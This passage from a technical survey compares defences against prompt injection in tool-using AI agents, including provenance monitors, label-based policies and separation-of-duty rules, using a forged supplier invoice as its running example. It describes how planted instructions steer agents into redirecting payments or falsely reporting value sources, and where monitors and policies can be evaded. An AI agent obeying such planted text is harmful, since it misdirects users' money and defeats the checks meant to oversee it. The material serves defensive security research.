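| Progent | 2% | 76% | 61% | 8.5 s | 32,100 |
| DRIFT | 2% | 70% | 62% | Not reported | Not reported |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 41% | 49.0 s | 81,000 |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 58% | 9.9 s | 47,400 |

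AuthGraph nearly doubled the time per task and used more than four times as many tokens. CaMeL stopped every attack, but it took about nine times as long as the undefended agent and completed far fewer tasks. AuthGraph's advantage over the other three is smaller than it looks from the first two columns, because those three all completed more tasks under attack.

When Wang and colleagues removed the argument-source check, attack success rose from 1 to 18 percent. It was 21 percent without the check on unexpected tools and 12 percent without the automatic block. Utility stayed at 77 or 78 percent in all three tests. One of the other checks can catch an attack that needs an extra tool, but a fraudster who redirects a payment the clerk requested needs no extra tool, so only the argument check can catch that attack.

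The results held up fairly well in other tests. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut attack success from 39 to 2 percent, while utility fell from 53 to 51 percent. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, utility fell further, from 50 to 37 percent.

Some of the figures Wang and colleagues give for rival systems should be read with caution. They put FIDES's task completion at about 25 percent, but Costa and colleagues' own results with GPT-4o and policy checks average 50 percent across the four settings. Wang and colleagues also credit FIDES with non-interference, a guarantee its designers explicitly disclaim.

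CaMeL's utility varies widely with the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier published results in which CaMeL completed 62.5 to 81.4 percent of tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini, depending on the setting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three settings and 1.4 percent in travel. These appear to be results under attack, since 1.4 percent is 2 of the 140 travel attack cases. The o4-mini figures are well above the 41 percent that Wang and colleagues measured under attack with GPT-4o.

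When other groups ran CaMeL without an attack, its utility was lower than the 53 percent Wang and colleagues measured. *Kairos* (2026) reported 38 percent with GPT-4.1, and in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks. Wang and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't seem unusually unfavorable to CaMeL, but the gap was measured with GPT-4o and may not apply to other models. The attack success rate against Progent also varied, from 2 percent in Wang and colleagues' test to 11.5 percent in *Kairos*, which used GPT-4.1 as Progent's policy model.

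### Sources that the agent reports itself

A monitor could also ask the agent where it got each value. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds fields to every tool's description in which the agent must name the source of each argument and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The monitor removes these fields before the tool runs, so the tool needs no changes. Unlike a text search, this method can give a source for a sum or a summary.

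But the attacker is trying to manipulate the same model that fills in the fields. The PDF could contain an instruction to report that the account number came from the clerk. Agent-Sentry therefore checks reports against the raw text. It also searches untrusted results for each value, whatever the agent reported, but skips values shorter than three characters to reduce chance matches. This can catch a false report about an account number, but a calculated total may not appear anywhere in the text.

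Agent-Sentry evaluates each consequential action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier examines the order of the tool calls and the sources of the arguments, then returns allow, block or ambiguous. Sequeira and colleagues built two versions, one trained on 17 numerical features and one that combines 11 handwritten detectors into rules.
2. If the result is ambiguous, the monitor checks sensitive values against a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
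3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the reported sources and short excerpts from the untrusted results.

The second stage improves on a plain list of approved values. In AgentDojo's office setting, lily.white@gmail.com is a proper recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others, so a list would have to allow the address in both or block it in both. In one attack, Agent-Sentry traced the address to a tool result, and the judge then found that the user had asked only to delete a calendar event.

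The fraudster's account number would probably reach the third stage. The judge has to block a value that came from a passage containing instructions to the agent and allow one that came from ordinary content the user asked the agent to use. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this won't reliably stop a convincing fake invoice containing the attacker's account number. The judge's instructions include a worked example of approving a payment to an account number read from a bill.

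In its headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3 percent of successful injections and allowed 95.1 percent of legitimate runs. The rule-based version produced this result, and its rules and list of known values were fitted to the same runs it was tested on, so the other results are more informative. Each cell gives the share of legitimate runs allowed, then the share of attacks blocked. Sequeira and colleagues created Agent-Sentry Bench, a set of 5,380 runs.

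| Fitted on | Tested on | Trained classifier | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Other tasks from Agent-Sentry Bench | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| Mainly AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | Not tested | 95.1% / 94.3% |

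Requests in Agent-Sentry Bench usually name at least one sensitive value, such as the account to pay. In AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the agent must often get every value from a file or an email, which makes legitimate calls resemble attacks. A company's results would therefore depend heavily on how its clerks phrase their requests. The 126 legitimate runs from the two older benchmarks are also too few to train the classifier well.

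These percentages aren't comparable with AuthGraph's. Agent-Sentry's utility is the share of recorded legitimate runs it would have let through, not the share of tasks an agent completed. The attack figure covers only attacks that had succeeded without a defence, so a block rate of 93.2 percent means about 7 percent of those attacks would still succeed.

On Agent-Sentry Bench, the trained version sent only 3.1 percent of decisions to the judge and added an average of 0.07 seconds per run. The judge alone allowed 98.0 percent of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4 percent of attacks. With a simpler, untuned prompt, the same model allowed only 82.0 percent of legitimate runs and blocked 75.5 percent of attacks, and this heavy dependence on the prompt makes it risky to use the judge as the last line of defence.

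### Grounding arguments in passages of text

Marking a whole PDF as untrusted blocks the honest invoice along with the forged one. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, instead try to separate the legitimate parts of a document from the suspicious ones. Their monitor keeps a graph of which texts and actions led to which others, and uses language models for four tasks:

- The segmenter divides each new tool result into passages and labels them benign or anomalous. It can follow the graph backwards to look for earlier text that supports a claim.
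- The grounder finds the passages that support each argument of a proposed action. An exact copy isn't necessary, so it can trace a total to a sentence that says to add a late fee to the January charge.
- If an anomalous passage supports an argument, the entailment checker tests whether the benign passages alone would justify the same value.
- The invariant checker tests whether the action stays within the user's original task.

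In one ARGUS example, a user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill. An attacker has added a note to the bill instructing the agent to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. Nothing earlier in the run supports this charge, so ARGUS blocks the extra transfer. The agent can still use the rest of the bill to make the requested payment.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on AgentLure, their own benchmark of 320 attacks written to fit the surrounding task. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and monitor, attack success fell from 28.8 to 3.8 percent, and utility without an attack fell from 92.5 to 87.5 percent. Token use rose by 24 percent. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 38.1 to 5.0 percent.

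Most of this protection came from finding suspicious passages rather than from tracing arguments. Attack success on AgentLure rose to 25.0 percent without the segmenter, which finds the passages, compared with 7.5 percent without the grounder, which traces the arguments. Relying on the segmenter is a weakness because it has to process the attacker's text, and an attacker can try to write passages that it will label benign.

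Weng and colleagues tested this with attackers who had the full design, all the prompts and a record of why each original attack had failed. The attackers, who had also built the benchmark, rewrote each attack, and the success rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent. For attacks hidden in messages between agents, it rose from 2.5 to 15.0 percent. They submitted only one final version of each attack, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues' attacker model revised its text after every failure. An attacker who kept revising would probably succeed more than 5.9 percent of the time.

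One rewritten attack that succeeded is almost the same as the Norden Paper fraud. It was a forged invoice in which the attacker's account was the only one available. ARGUS allowed the payment because the account number was grounded in a plausible passage and the payment matched the user's task. Weng and colleagues conclude that the monitor would need outside help, such as signed records or a check on who issued the invoice.

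### Paraphrase and influence without copying

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for influence that a simple text search would miss. It audits runs after they end, so it can't stop a payment, but it could help a company find which other actions relied on the fraudster's PDF. It saves its graph between sessions, so it can connect a document stored on Monday with a report written on Thursday.

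When the agent calls a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint looks for evidence in this order:

1. It adds a unique random string to each untrusted result and checks whether the string appears in the call's arguments.
2. It measures how many characters an argument shares with the source.
3. It compares their meaning using embeddings, numerical representations of text, and reports a match if their similarity is at least 0.60. The usual threshold for text retrieved from memory is 0.85.
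4. It repeats the comparison on small pieces of the source, because a short planted passage could get lost in a long page.
5. If it still finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained neutral text.

The second step uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both texts:

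score = length of LCS(source, argument) / length of the shorter text

A score of 0.15 is normally enough for a match, which is a very low threshold for account numbers. A German account number has 22 characters, so four shared characters give 4/22 = 0.18. Two accounts at the same bank usually share an eight-digit bank code, which gives at least 8/22 = 0.36. NeuroTaint could therefore link a legitimate payment to a document that contains only another customer's account number.

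*Ghost in the Agent* tests the system on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per run. The results differed greatly by type:

| Scenario | Cases | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or near-exact copying | 60 | 60 |
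| Paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 |
| Reuse in a later session or by another agent | 30 | 28 |
| Influence only on the choice of action | 40 | 37 |
| Source and action both present, but no flow | 140 | 139 |
| Similar topic, but no flow | 14 | 0 |

NeuroTaint missed a sixth of the repeated paraphrases and wrongly reported a flow in all 14 cases where the source and the action shared only a topic. Such false reports would be a serious problem in accounts payable, where almost every document concerns invoices, suppliers and payments.

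The near-perfect result in the 140 cases may also be too favourable. The test used a much stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for what *Ghost in the Agent* calls "safe-control policies". If these were the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the settings partly depended on the answer the test was supposed to find. A company wouldn't know in advance which runs should get the stricter threshold.

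The last step relies on a language model's opinion about what the agent would have done. *ActGuard* measures something similar using the probabilities that a model assigns to tool names. Let q be the user's request, H the history of the run, f the unexpected tool that the agent chose, and f₀ the most probable of the expected tools. H∖s is the history with passage s hidden, and |f| is the number of tokens in the tool's name. The score for passage s is

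Δ(s) = (1/|f|) log [P(f | q, H) / P(f | q, H∖s)] − (1/|f₀|) log [P(f₀ | q, H) / P(f₀ | q, H∖s)]

A high score means that the passage made the unexpected tool more probable relative to the expected one. For example, if hiding the PDF makes `update_supplier` much less probable but hardly affects `send_payment`, the PDF probably caused the attempt to change the supplier's records. ActGuard merges passages with nearly the same meaning, because hiding one copy would have little effect while another remained. The method requires access to a model's probabilities, and it explains the choice of tool but not of account number.

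### Which verdicts are deterministic

A deterministic verdict is always the same for the same trace and settings. That makes it easier to test and audit, but it can still be wrong if the trace, the settings or the reported sources are wrong.

| Method | What it relies on | Deterministic verdicts | Verdicts from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The trace and a list of trusted sources | All | None |
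| AuthGraph | A plan based on the user's request | Blocks unauthorized tools after the plan ends; accepts exact values found in the named results | Unexpected tools during the plan; exact values that the search doesn't find; derived values and values from the request |
| Agent-Sentry | The agent's reports, text checks and earlier runs | The first two stages | Calls that remain ambiguous |
| ARGUS | Models that label and trace passages | Lets read-only calls run | All checks on consequential actions |
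| NeuroTaint | Text overlap, similarity and a model's opinion | The first four steps | Influence that leaves no match in the text |

Even AuthGraph's deterministic verdicts depend on a plan that a language model wrote. Once the plan exists, code can accept an argument without a model's help, but it can't reject one. For a protected argument such as a bank account number, a safer monitor would do the reverse and block automatic payment unless code found the number in the clerk's request or the supplier's record. A model could still help a person investigate a mismatch, but its verdict alone wouldn't release the money.

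## Policies that decide on labelled arguments

The policy decision point has a label for each argument, which either the agent's program carried along or a monitor inferred. In designs like FIDES, it also has a label for the choice of tool, which records whether the planning model had read anything untrusted when it proposed the call. It applies a policy to these labels to decide on the call.

Kolluri and colleagues give a general rule. The policy sets a limit π_f for the choice of tool and limits π₁ to πₙ for the arguments. If the choice of tool has the label ℓ and the arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the call passes if

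ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

In other words, no label may be more restrictive than its limit. The limit ⊤, the top of the order, accepts every label, and harmless tools get it throughout. A company might set these integrity limits for `send_payment`:

| Part of the call | Limit | The clerk typed the number | The number came from the PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
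| Payee | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Account number | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Amount | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Reference | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Result | | Allow | Deny or ask |

The limit for the reference matters as much as the limit for the account number. The reference comes from the PDF, so the basic policy from Costa and colleagues, which requires the join of all the labels to be trusted, would block the legitimate payment too.

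### Trusted action and permitted flow

Kolluri and colleagues build most of their policies from two basic ones, called trusted action and permitted flow. Trusted action requires a trusted choice of tool and a trusted value for each argument that needs one. Permitted flow applies to tools that send data out and requires that every recipient is allowed to read the data.

Permitted flow fits the same rule once reader lists are put in order. A shorter list is more restrictive, so for two lists S and R,

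S ⊑ R exactly when R ⊆ S

If R is the list of recipients and S is the list of the data's permitted readers, S must include everyone in R. A document that only Alex and Priya may read can go to Priya, but not to Priya and Marco.

A company can use either policy alone or combine them. For a tool that sends data out, the results are:

| Policy | Trusted call, permitted recipients | Trusted call, one recipient not permitted | Untrusted call, permitted recipients | Untrusted call, one recipient not permitted |
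|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted flow | Allow | Block | Allow | Block |
| Trusted action | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| Either is enough | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Both must hold | Allow | Block | Block | Block |

Permitted flow alone limits what an attack can leak, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. The fraudster's PDF could make the agent post "Norden Paper has a new account" in the finance team's channel, and the policy would allow the post because everyone in the channel is permitted to read it.

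Kolluri and colleagues accept either policy for tools that send data out, so a trusted call can declassify data, releasing it to someone its label doesn't permit. Costa and colleagues call this a form of robust declassification and cite a 2004 paper by Andrew Myers, Andrei Sabelfeld and Steve Zdancewic. It is robust because an attacker can't trigger the release. The policy is based on the assumption that the user wanted the data to go out if nothing untrusted influenced the call.

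That assumption can be wrong even without an attacker. A model may misread the request and send a confidential file to the wrong colleague, and the policy would treat the mistake as a deliberate release. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against the model's own errors.

They also tested trusted action on a web-browsing agent, using WASP, a benchmark that plants attacks in forum posts and in issues on a code-hosting site. Seven of the agent's twelve tools, including those for clicking and typing, required a trusted context. The other five, such as scrolling, were unrestricted. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and site. With Prudentia, their planner, no attacks succeeded and no call needed human approval. However, the tasks suited the policy because users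 asked only for a comment or an upvote, so the agent never had to read a post to decide what to do next.

### Labels as attributes in OPA and Cedar

A company doesn't need a special policy engine for these rules. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source engine, evaluates policies written in a language called Rego against a JSON document named `input`. Cedar, a policy language from AWS, evaluates a request with a principal, an action, a resource and a record of further attributes called `context`. Labels can go into either one as ordinary data. In Cedar, a rule for the payment might look like this:

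```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource)
when {
  context.labels.call == "trusted" &&
  context.labels.payee == "trusted" &&
  context.labels.account == "trusted" &&
  context.labels.amount == "trusted"
};
```

The engine treats "trusted" as a string and has no built-in support for joins or label ordering. With two integrity levels, an equality test is enough. For reader lists, the rule needs a set operation, such as Cedar's `containsAll`, to check that the permitted readers include every recipient.

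The agent's program must set these attributes, because a planning model that wrote its own labels could be manipulated into writing "trusted". The product must also provide a field for them. AWS's AgentCore uses Cedar, but AgentCore's context has no field for labels.

Cedar denies a call unless a `permit` rule applies, so under the payment rule it denies the payment if the account has no label. But Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. If the company instead wrote a broad `permit` rule and a `forbid` rule for untrusted accounts, a missing label could cause an error in the `forbid` rule and let the payment through. Cedar also returns only allow or deny, so asking a human takes extra logic outside the engine, whereas a Rego policy can return "ask" directly.

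### Microsoft's policy for a Teams message

Microsoft published a complete Rego policy for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. It uses two additions to the language. One looks up the effective label of any part of the call. The other lets the policy call read-only tools on the server, which it uses to fetch the channel's current members. The policy then calculates

missing = channel members − permitted readers of the message

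Suppose Alex's agent has written a message that only Alex and Priya may read, and the channel's members are Alex, Priya and Marco. Then

missing = {Alex, Priya, Marco} − {Alex, Priya} = {Marco}

The policy tries four branches in order and stops at the first whose condition holds.

| Branch | Condition | Decision | In a trusted context | In an untrusted context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The context is trusted | Allow | Holds, so the message goes out | Fails |
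| 2 | `count(missing) == 0` | Allow | Not reached | Fails, because the count is 1 |
| 3 | `count(missing) >= 0` | Ask | Not reached | Holds, so Alex has to decide |
| 4 | None | Deny | Not reached | Not reached |

In the trusted context, Marco receives the message although its label doesn't permit him to. This is robust declassification, which is right if Alex asked the agent to share the figures with that channel. In the untrusted context, the agent may have read a stranger's email instructing it to post the figures, so the policy shows Alex a warning with Marco's user ID. If Marco weren't in the channel, the policy would allow the message in both contexts, under branch 1 in the trusted one and branch 2 in the untrusted one.

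The final denial is almost impossible to reach. A set can't have fewer than zero members, so branch 3 holds whenever `missing` has a value. Branch 4 is therefore reached only when `missing`, or the warning built from it, is undefined, which is Rego's term for an expression without a value.

Under Rego's usual rules, branch 2 would allow the message if the lookup of the channel's members returned an error instead of a list. The policy collects the members' IDs with a set comprehension, which produces an empty set when it has no list to read, so `missing` would also be empty. The policy would deny the message only after a more unusual failure, such as a user ID that isn't text, which would prevent it from building the warning. A safer version would first deny any call for which the member list is empty, since a channel that Alex can post to has at least one member.

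Branch 1 also has a gap, because it checks the label on the call as a whole but not the label on the channel's ID. An agent that uses hidden variables can make a trusted call with an ID extracted from an untrusted email. An outsider would then have chosen the destination, but the policy would still treat the release as Alex's decision. Kolluri and colleagues' version of trusted action can prevent this by also requiring the channel ID to be labelled trusted.

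### Limits on values and limits on sources

A policy can also restrict an argument's value without any information about its source. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, for example allowing Slack messages only to the user "alice". Conditions can compare numbers, search lists or match text patterns. `forbid` rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

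Writing such rules for every request would be tedious, so a language model does it. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose an update. Because an attacker could have written that result, an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the update P′ takes effect automatically only if

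A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. An injection therefore can't add to the allowed calls without that approval.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. These tests approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before an attacker could influence it. Only 6 percent of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests that a more careful user would have few to review.

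A value limit works well for the payment to Norden Paper if the clerk typed the account number. The first policy can name that number, and a payment to any other account fails. If the clerk didn't type one, the first policy might allow `send_payment` with any account number. The agent then opens the fraudster's PDF, and the model proposes restricting payments to the account number in it. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so it takes effect automatically, and the agent can pay only the fraudster's account.

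The solver made no error, because the old policy already allowed that payment. Shi and colleagues' own example also fixes the Slack recipient from the result of an earlier tool call. They exclude attacks that need no more privileges than the user's task does. If the first policy had omitted `send_payment`, adding it would be an expansion, but the approver would see an account number with no indication of its source.

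A source limit would block the number from the PDF in both cases. But it wouldn't stop the clerk from typing 82,000 euros instead of 8,200, since the wrong amount would still be trusted. One rule can combine both kinds of limit, for example by requiring a trusted account number and an amount below 10,000 euros.

### PACT's rules for each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) make a general case for judging arguments separately in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*. They compare two emails whose text comes from a web page. The user names the recipient of the legitimate email, while the web page names the recipient in the attack. A policy with one trust threshold for the whole call must block both or allow both, but a policy with separate limits for the recipient and the text can block only the attack.

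Their monitor, PACT, bases the limits on the role that each argument plays:

- `target` is a destination, such as a recipient, a web address or an account.
- `command` is something to execute, such as a shell command or a database query.
- `credential` is a secret, such as a password.
- `content` is text to pass on, such as the body of an email.
- `selector` picks an object.
- `control` is a setting that changes the tool's behaviour.

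PACT ranks sources in four trust levels, from highest to lowest: trusted constants, the user, tool outputs, and external data. An argument passes if its trust level is high enough for its role, none of its sources is on a forbidden list, and no required check is outstanding. When values combine, the result keeps all their sources and the lowest of their trust levels.

Roles save work because a company can set one rule for all destinations instead of one for every tool. PACT assigns roles automatically from the tool's description and the names of its arguments. An account number is a `target`, so PACT would block one that came from the PDF. A payment amount doesn't fit neatly into any of the six roles, so someone should check which role PACT assigns it. CXI, another 2026 design, also sorts a call's fields into classes.

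FIDES and CaMeL can both check the labels of individual arguments, although the policies that Costa and colleagues tested didn't. Fan and colleagues undersell both systems by presenting them as checking only whole calls. PACT's additions are the roles and the automatic way of assigning them.

In a first test, the researchers supplied the correct source of every value. PACT got all 17 cases right, apparently nine legitimate calls and eight attacks. A simplified version of CaMeL stopped every attack but blocked six legitimate calls. A simplified FIDES blocked three legitimate calls and missed five attacks. This confirms the argument about the two emails, but it doesn't show how the full systems would perform.

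The AgentDojo test was more realistic because PACT had to infer both roles and sources. It covered the 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. The attack percentages Fan and colleagues report correspond to whole numbers out of 27.

| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Utility, PACT | Successful attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 2 of 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 3 of 27 |
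| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 of 27 |

According to the results table, no attack succeeded against PACT or CaMeL, although the accompanying text gives figures for PACT on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus that imply one success each. PACT's gain in utility over CaMeL is substantial, at 7 to 16 percentage points. The security result is much weaker evidence, because at most three attacks per model worked even without a defence. The version of FIDES in this test probably doesn't represent it fairly, because it allowed as many successful attacks as having no defence, or one more, whereas Costa and colleagues recorded none with policy checks on.

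Fan and colleagues also tried checking each argument against one common threshold, without roles. A strict threshold stopped all 27 attacks but left utility at 14.4 percent. A lenient one raised utility to 18.6 percent but stopped only 25 attacks. PACT also reached 18.6 percent utility and stopped 26. These differences amount to only four user tasks and one or two attacks. The effects were clearer in a controlled test, where removing roles lowered utility from 100 to 40 percent. When PACT did not keep a record of a value's sources between tool calls, security fell from 100 to 80 percent, because an attacker's text could pass through an intermediate tool and no longer be traced to its source.

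PACT's weak point is inferring each argument's role and source. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role 87.1 percent of the time and the right source 77.4 percent. PACT uses the stricter label when it is unsure, but Fan and colleagues say the most important remaining failure is giving tool outputs too much trust. When the argument is an account number, too much trust is more dangerous than too little.

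PACT also sets no trust limit on the choice of tool. If the clerk has already paid Norden Paper, a planted instruction to "send the payment again" could make the agent repeat the call with the payee, amount and account number the clerk gave, and every argument would pass. Fan and colleagues place such attacks outside PACT's scope. Kolluri and colleagues' rule can block the second payment, because the planted instruction would make the choice of tool untrusted.

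### PACE and checks against the user's request

A policy might not need provenance if it could check each call's effects against what the user asked for. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both provenance and this check, so the two approaches can be compared.

The first check, path confinement, uses provenance. PACE keeps a graph of the data, tools and resources in a run, with a connection wherever information could have passed from one to another. When the agent proposes a call with an unsafe effect, PACE looks for paths to that effect from untrusted or protected data, then searches for the least disruptive set of connections to cut. Removing a single argument is rarely safe, because the model might not have made the call without it, so PACE usually blocks the whole call.

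The second check compares the call's effects with the user's request. Ordinary code turns the request into a capability, which is a grant of authority with limits on its purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. Text written by the agent's model can't extend this grant. PACE breaks the proposed call down into effects, such as writing to a particular file, and tests each one against nine conditions. Some of these conditions also use an argument's provenance.

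Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three recent models. They made 79 comparisons with other defences, each covering one kind of attack on one model. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for the lowest in 14 and was beaten in three. Each defence that beat it completed far fewer tasks or did noticeably worse on the benchmark's own measure. Compared with an undefended agent, PACE lost at most 2.92 percentage points of utility on the full benchmarks.

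To find out which parts mattered, they ran 1,167 cases with every combination of the two checks and a third component, boundary adaptation, which mainly reduces needless refusals. All these runs used the model Qwen-3.8-27B. The table gives the results for AgentDojo, AgentDyn and PASB, a benchmark of attacks on personal assistants.

| Benchmark and measure | No checks | Path check | Effect check | Effect check and adaptation | All three |
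|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success | 37.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, utility | 76.8% | 13.6% | 64.6% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| AgentDyn, attack success | 25.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, utility | 66.7% | 0% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| PASB, attack success | 41.4% | 31.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PASB, utility | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues credit most of the security gains to the effect check. The path check also stopped the attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but only by blocking nearly everything. Adding the path check to the other two components lowered attack success only on WASP, where three of 24 attacks had succeeded without it. Boundary adaptation alone also stopped those three, so the difference may be due to chance. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once and claim no statistical significance.

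Provenance may add more than the PACE results suggest. The path check in effect accepts or rejects whole calls, an approach that Fan and colleagues criticize, and its low utility supports their criticism. In the tested configuration, PACE can also restore a call that the path check blocked if the call passes the effect check, so the study had little chance of showing what provenance could catch that the effect check missed. AuthGraph's source check applies to individual arguments, and removing it raised attack success from 1 to 18 percent.

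This rule for restoring calls is also one way the tested system differs from the one in the proof. Li and colleagues prove that a protected value can't reach an unsafe effect along any path the graph fully represents, provided that the data and effects have correct labels and the cut takes effect. The proof covers a configuration called PACE-C, which always keeps the cut and checks the final version of the call again. All the experiments used PACE-P, which can restore blocked calls, repair a call without rechecking it, and release some low-impact calls that fail the authorization or budget test. The experiments therefore measured the low attack rates on a system without the full guarantee.

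Li and colleagues' audit gives a better idea of where provenance is needed. They tested whether the attacker's intended call in each of the original 629 AgentDojo cases would fail the condition that the user's request authorizes it. It failed in 375 cases. In the other 254, the request was broad enough for the call to meet that condition. Banking was among the worst settings, with 84 of its 144 attacks inside the user's authority. PACE also faced an attacker that revised its text after each failure, and none of 30 attacks succeeded, but that test used only calls outside the user's authority and left out banking.

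The payment to Norden Paper shows why banking is difficult. If the clerk types the account number, comparing the call with the request is enough to catch the fraudster's number, and labels add little. If the clerk only asks the agent to pay the latest invoice, the request covers a payment of 8,200 euros to Norden Paper but doesn't specify the account. An effect check must then accept any account or block the payment. A source limit lets the company add its own rule that the number must come from the vendor-master record.

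## Separation-of-duty rules that use provenance

A policy that accepts account numbers only from the vendor-master record depends on the people who edit that record. Suppose Bob in accounts payable can both edit suppliers' bank details and approve payments. He replaces Norden Paper's account number with his own and then approves the next invoice. The number comes from the right source and has a trusted label, so the policy allows the payment. Separation of duty is meant to prevent this, but companies usually enforce it by comparing the identities behind the two steps, and that comparison can miss Bob when agents carry out the steps.

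### Conflicts that an identity check misses

A company has to choose whether the check compares people or agents. Each choice misses something:

| What happens | Check compares people | Check compares agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bob edits the record through one agent and approves the payment through another | Finds the conflict | Misses it |
| Alice has an agent edit the record, and Carol has the same agent approve the payment | Misses it | Finds the conflict |
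| Bob emails the number to Alice, her agent enters it, and Bob approves through his own agent | Misses it | Misses it |

In the middle row, an instruction planted in a supplier's PDF could steer both the edit and the approval because they share an agent. In the last row, Bob performed only one of the steps but supplied the value for the other, which a list of who performed each step won't show.

### Clark and Wilson, and Brewer and Nash

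The classic model of separation of duty in computing comes from Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They divide a purchase into four steps: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorizing payment. If a different person performs each step, a false payment requires a conspiracy. In their model, people can change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of permitted combinations of the form

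(user, program, data)

For the invoice, the list might contain (Alice, `edit_supplier`, Norden Paper's record) and (Carol, `approve_payment`, Norden Paper's invoices). Somebody has to certify that the list as a whole keeps the duties apart. A language model is a poor fit for the middle position of an entry because nobody can certify in advance what it will do, but the tools it calls can go there.

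The list works if Bob always has the same duty. A small company may want him to perform either duty, as long as he doesn't perform both for the same invoice. The list would then contain both of his combinations, so both of his calls would pass even for the same invoice.

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalized a rule that leaves people this kind of choice. It comes from finance, where an analyst who advises companies must not have inside information about two competitors. The system groups files by company and groups competing companies into classes. A user may open file r only if, for every file c that the user has already opened,

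class(c) ≠ class(r) or company(c) = company(r)

A new analyst can open any file. After opening one about Oil Company A, the analyst may still open Bank A's files but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's files first, the rule would block Oil Company A's files instead.

The decision therefore depends on a table of who has opened what. Brewer and Nash argue that fixed labels can't replace this table. If an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over a company's files, the labels don't show whether the colleague has already read a competitor's.

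The same rule applies to the invoice if "change the account" and "approve the payment" replace the two competitors. Whoever does one for a given invoice may not do the other. Brewer and Nash also prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, so the invoice needs at least two people.

They require each row of the table to represent a person. If a row represented a person using a particular program, an analyst could open two competitors' files by using two programs, just as Bob can get past a check on agents by using two agents.

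Brewer and Nash also restrict writing. Otherwise, an analyst with access to Oil Company A and Bank A could copy oil data into the bank's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B would read it. Bob's email to Alice gets around a restriction in a similar way, by going through a second person.

### Separation of duty from a provenance graph

Nguyen, Park and Sandhu (2013), in *A Provenance-based Access Control Model for Dynamic Separation of Duties*, use a graph to record what people did with data, which a table of who opened what doesn't show. The model extends a base model they published in 2012. Each completed action is a node with links to the objects it used, the objects it produced and the session that controlled it. The system attaches the acting user and the user's current roles to the action, because one session can perform several actions in different roles. A policy specifies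 a path through the graph, and the policy decision point follows the path to find the people or actions that the rule concerns.

Their running example is a system for grading homework, and the table also applies each kind of rule to the invoice.

| Kind of rule | Example from Nguyen and colleagues | Equivalent for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Nobody is active as student and reviewer at once | Nobody is active as record editor and approver at once |
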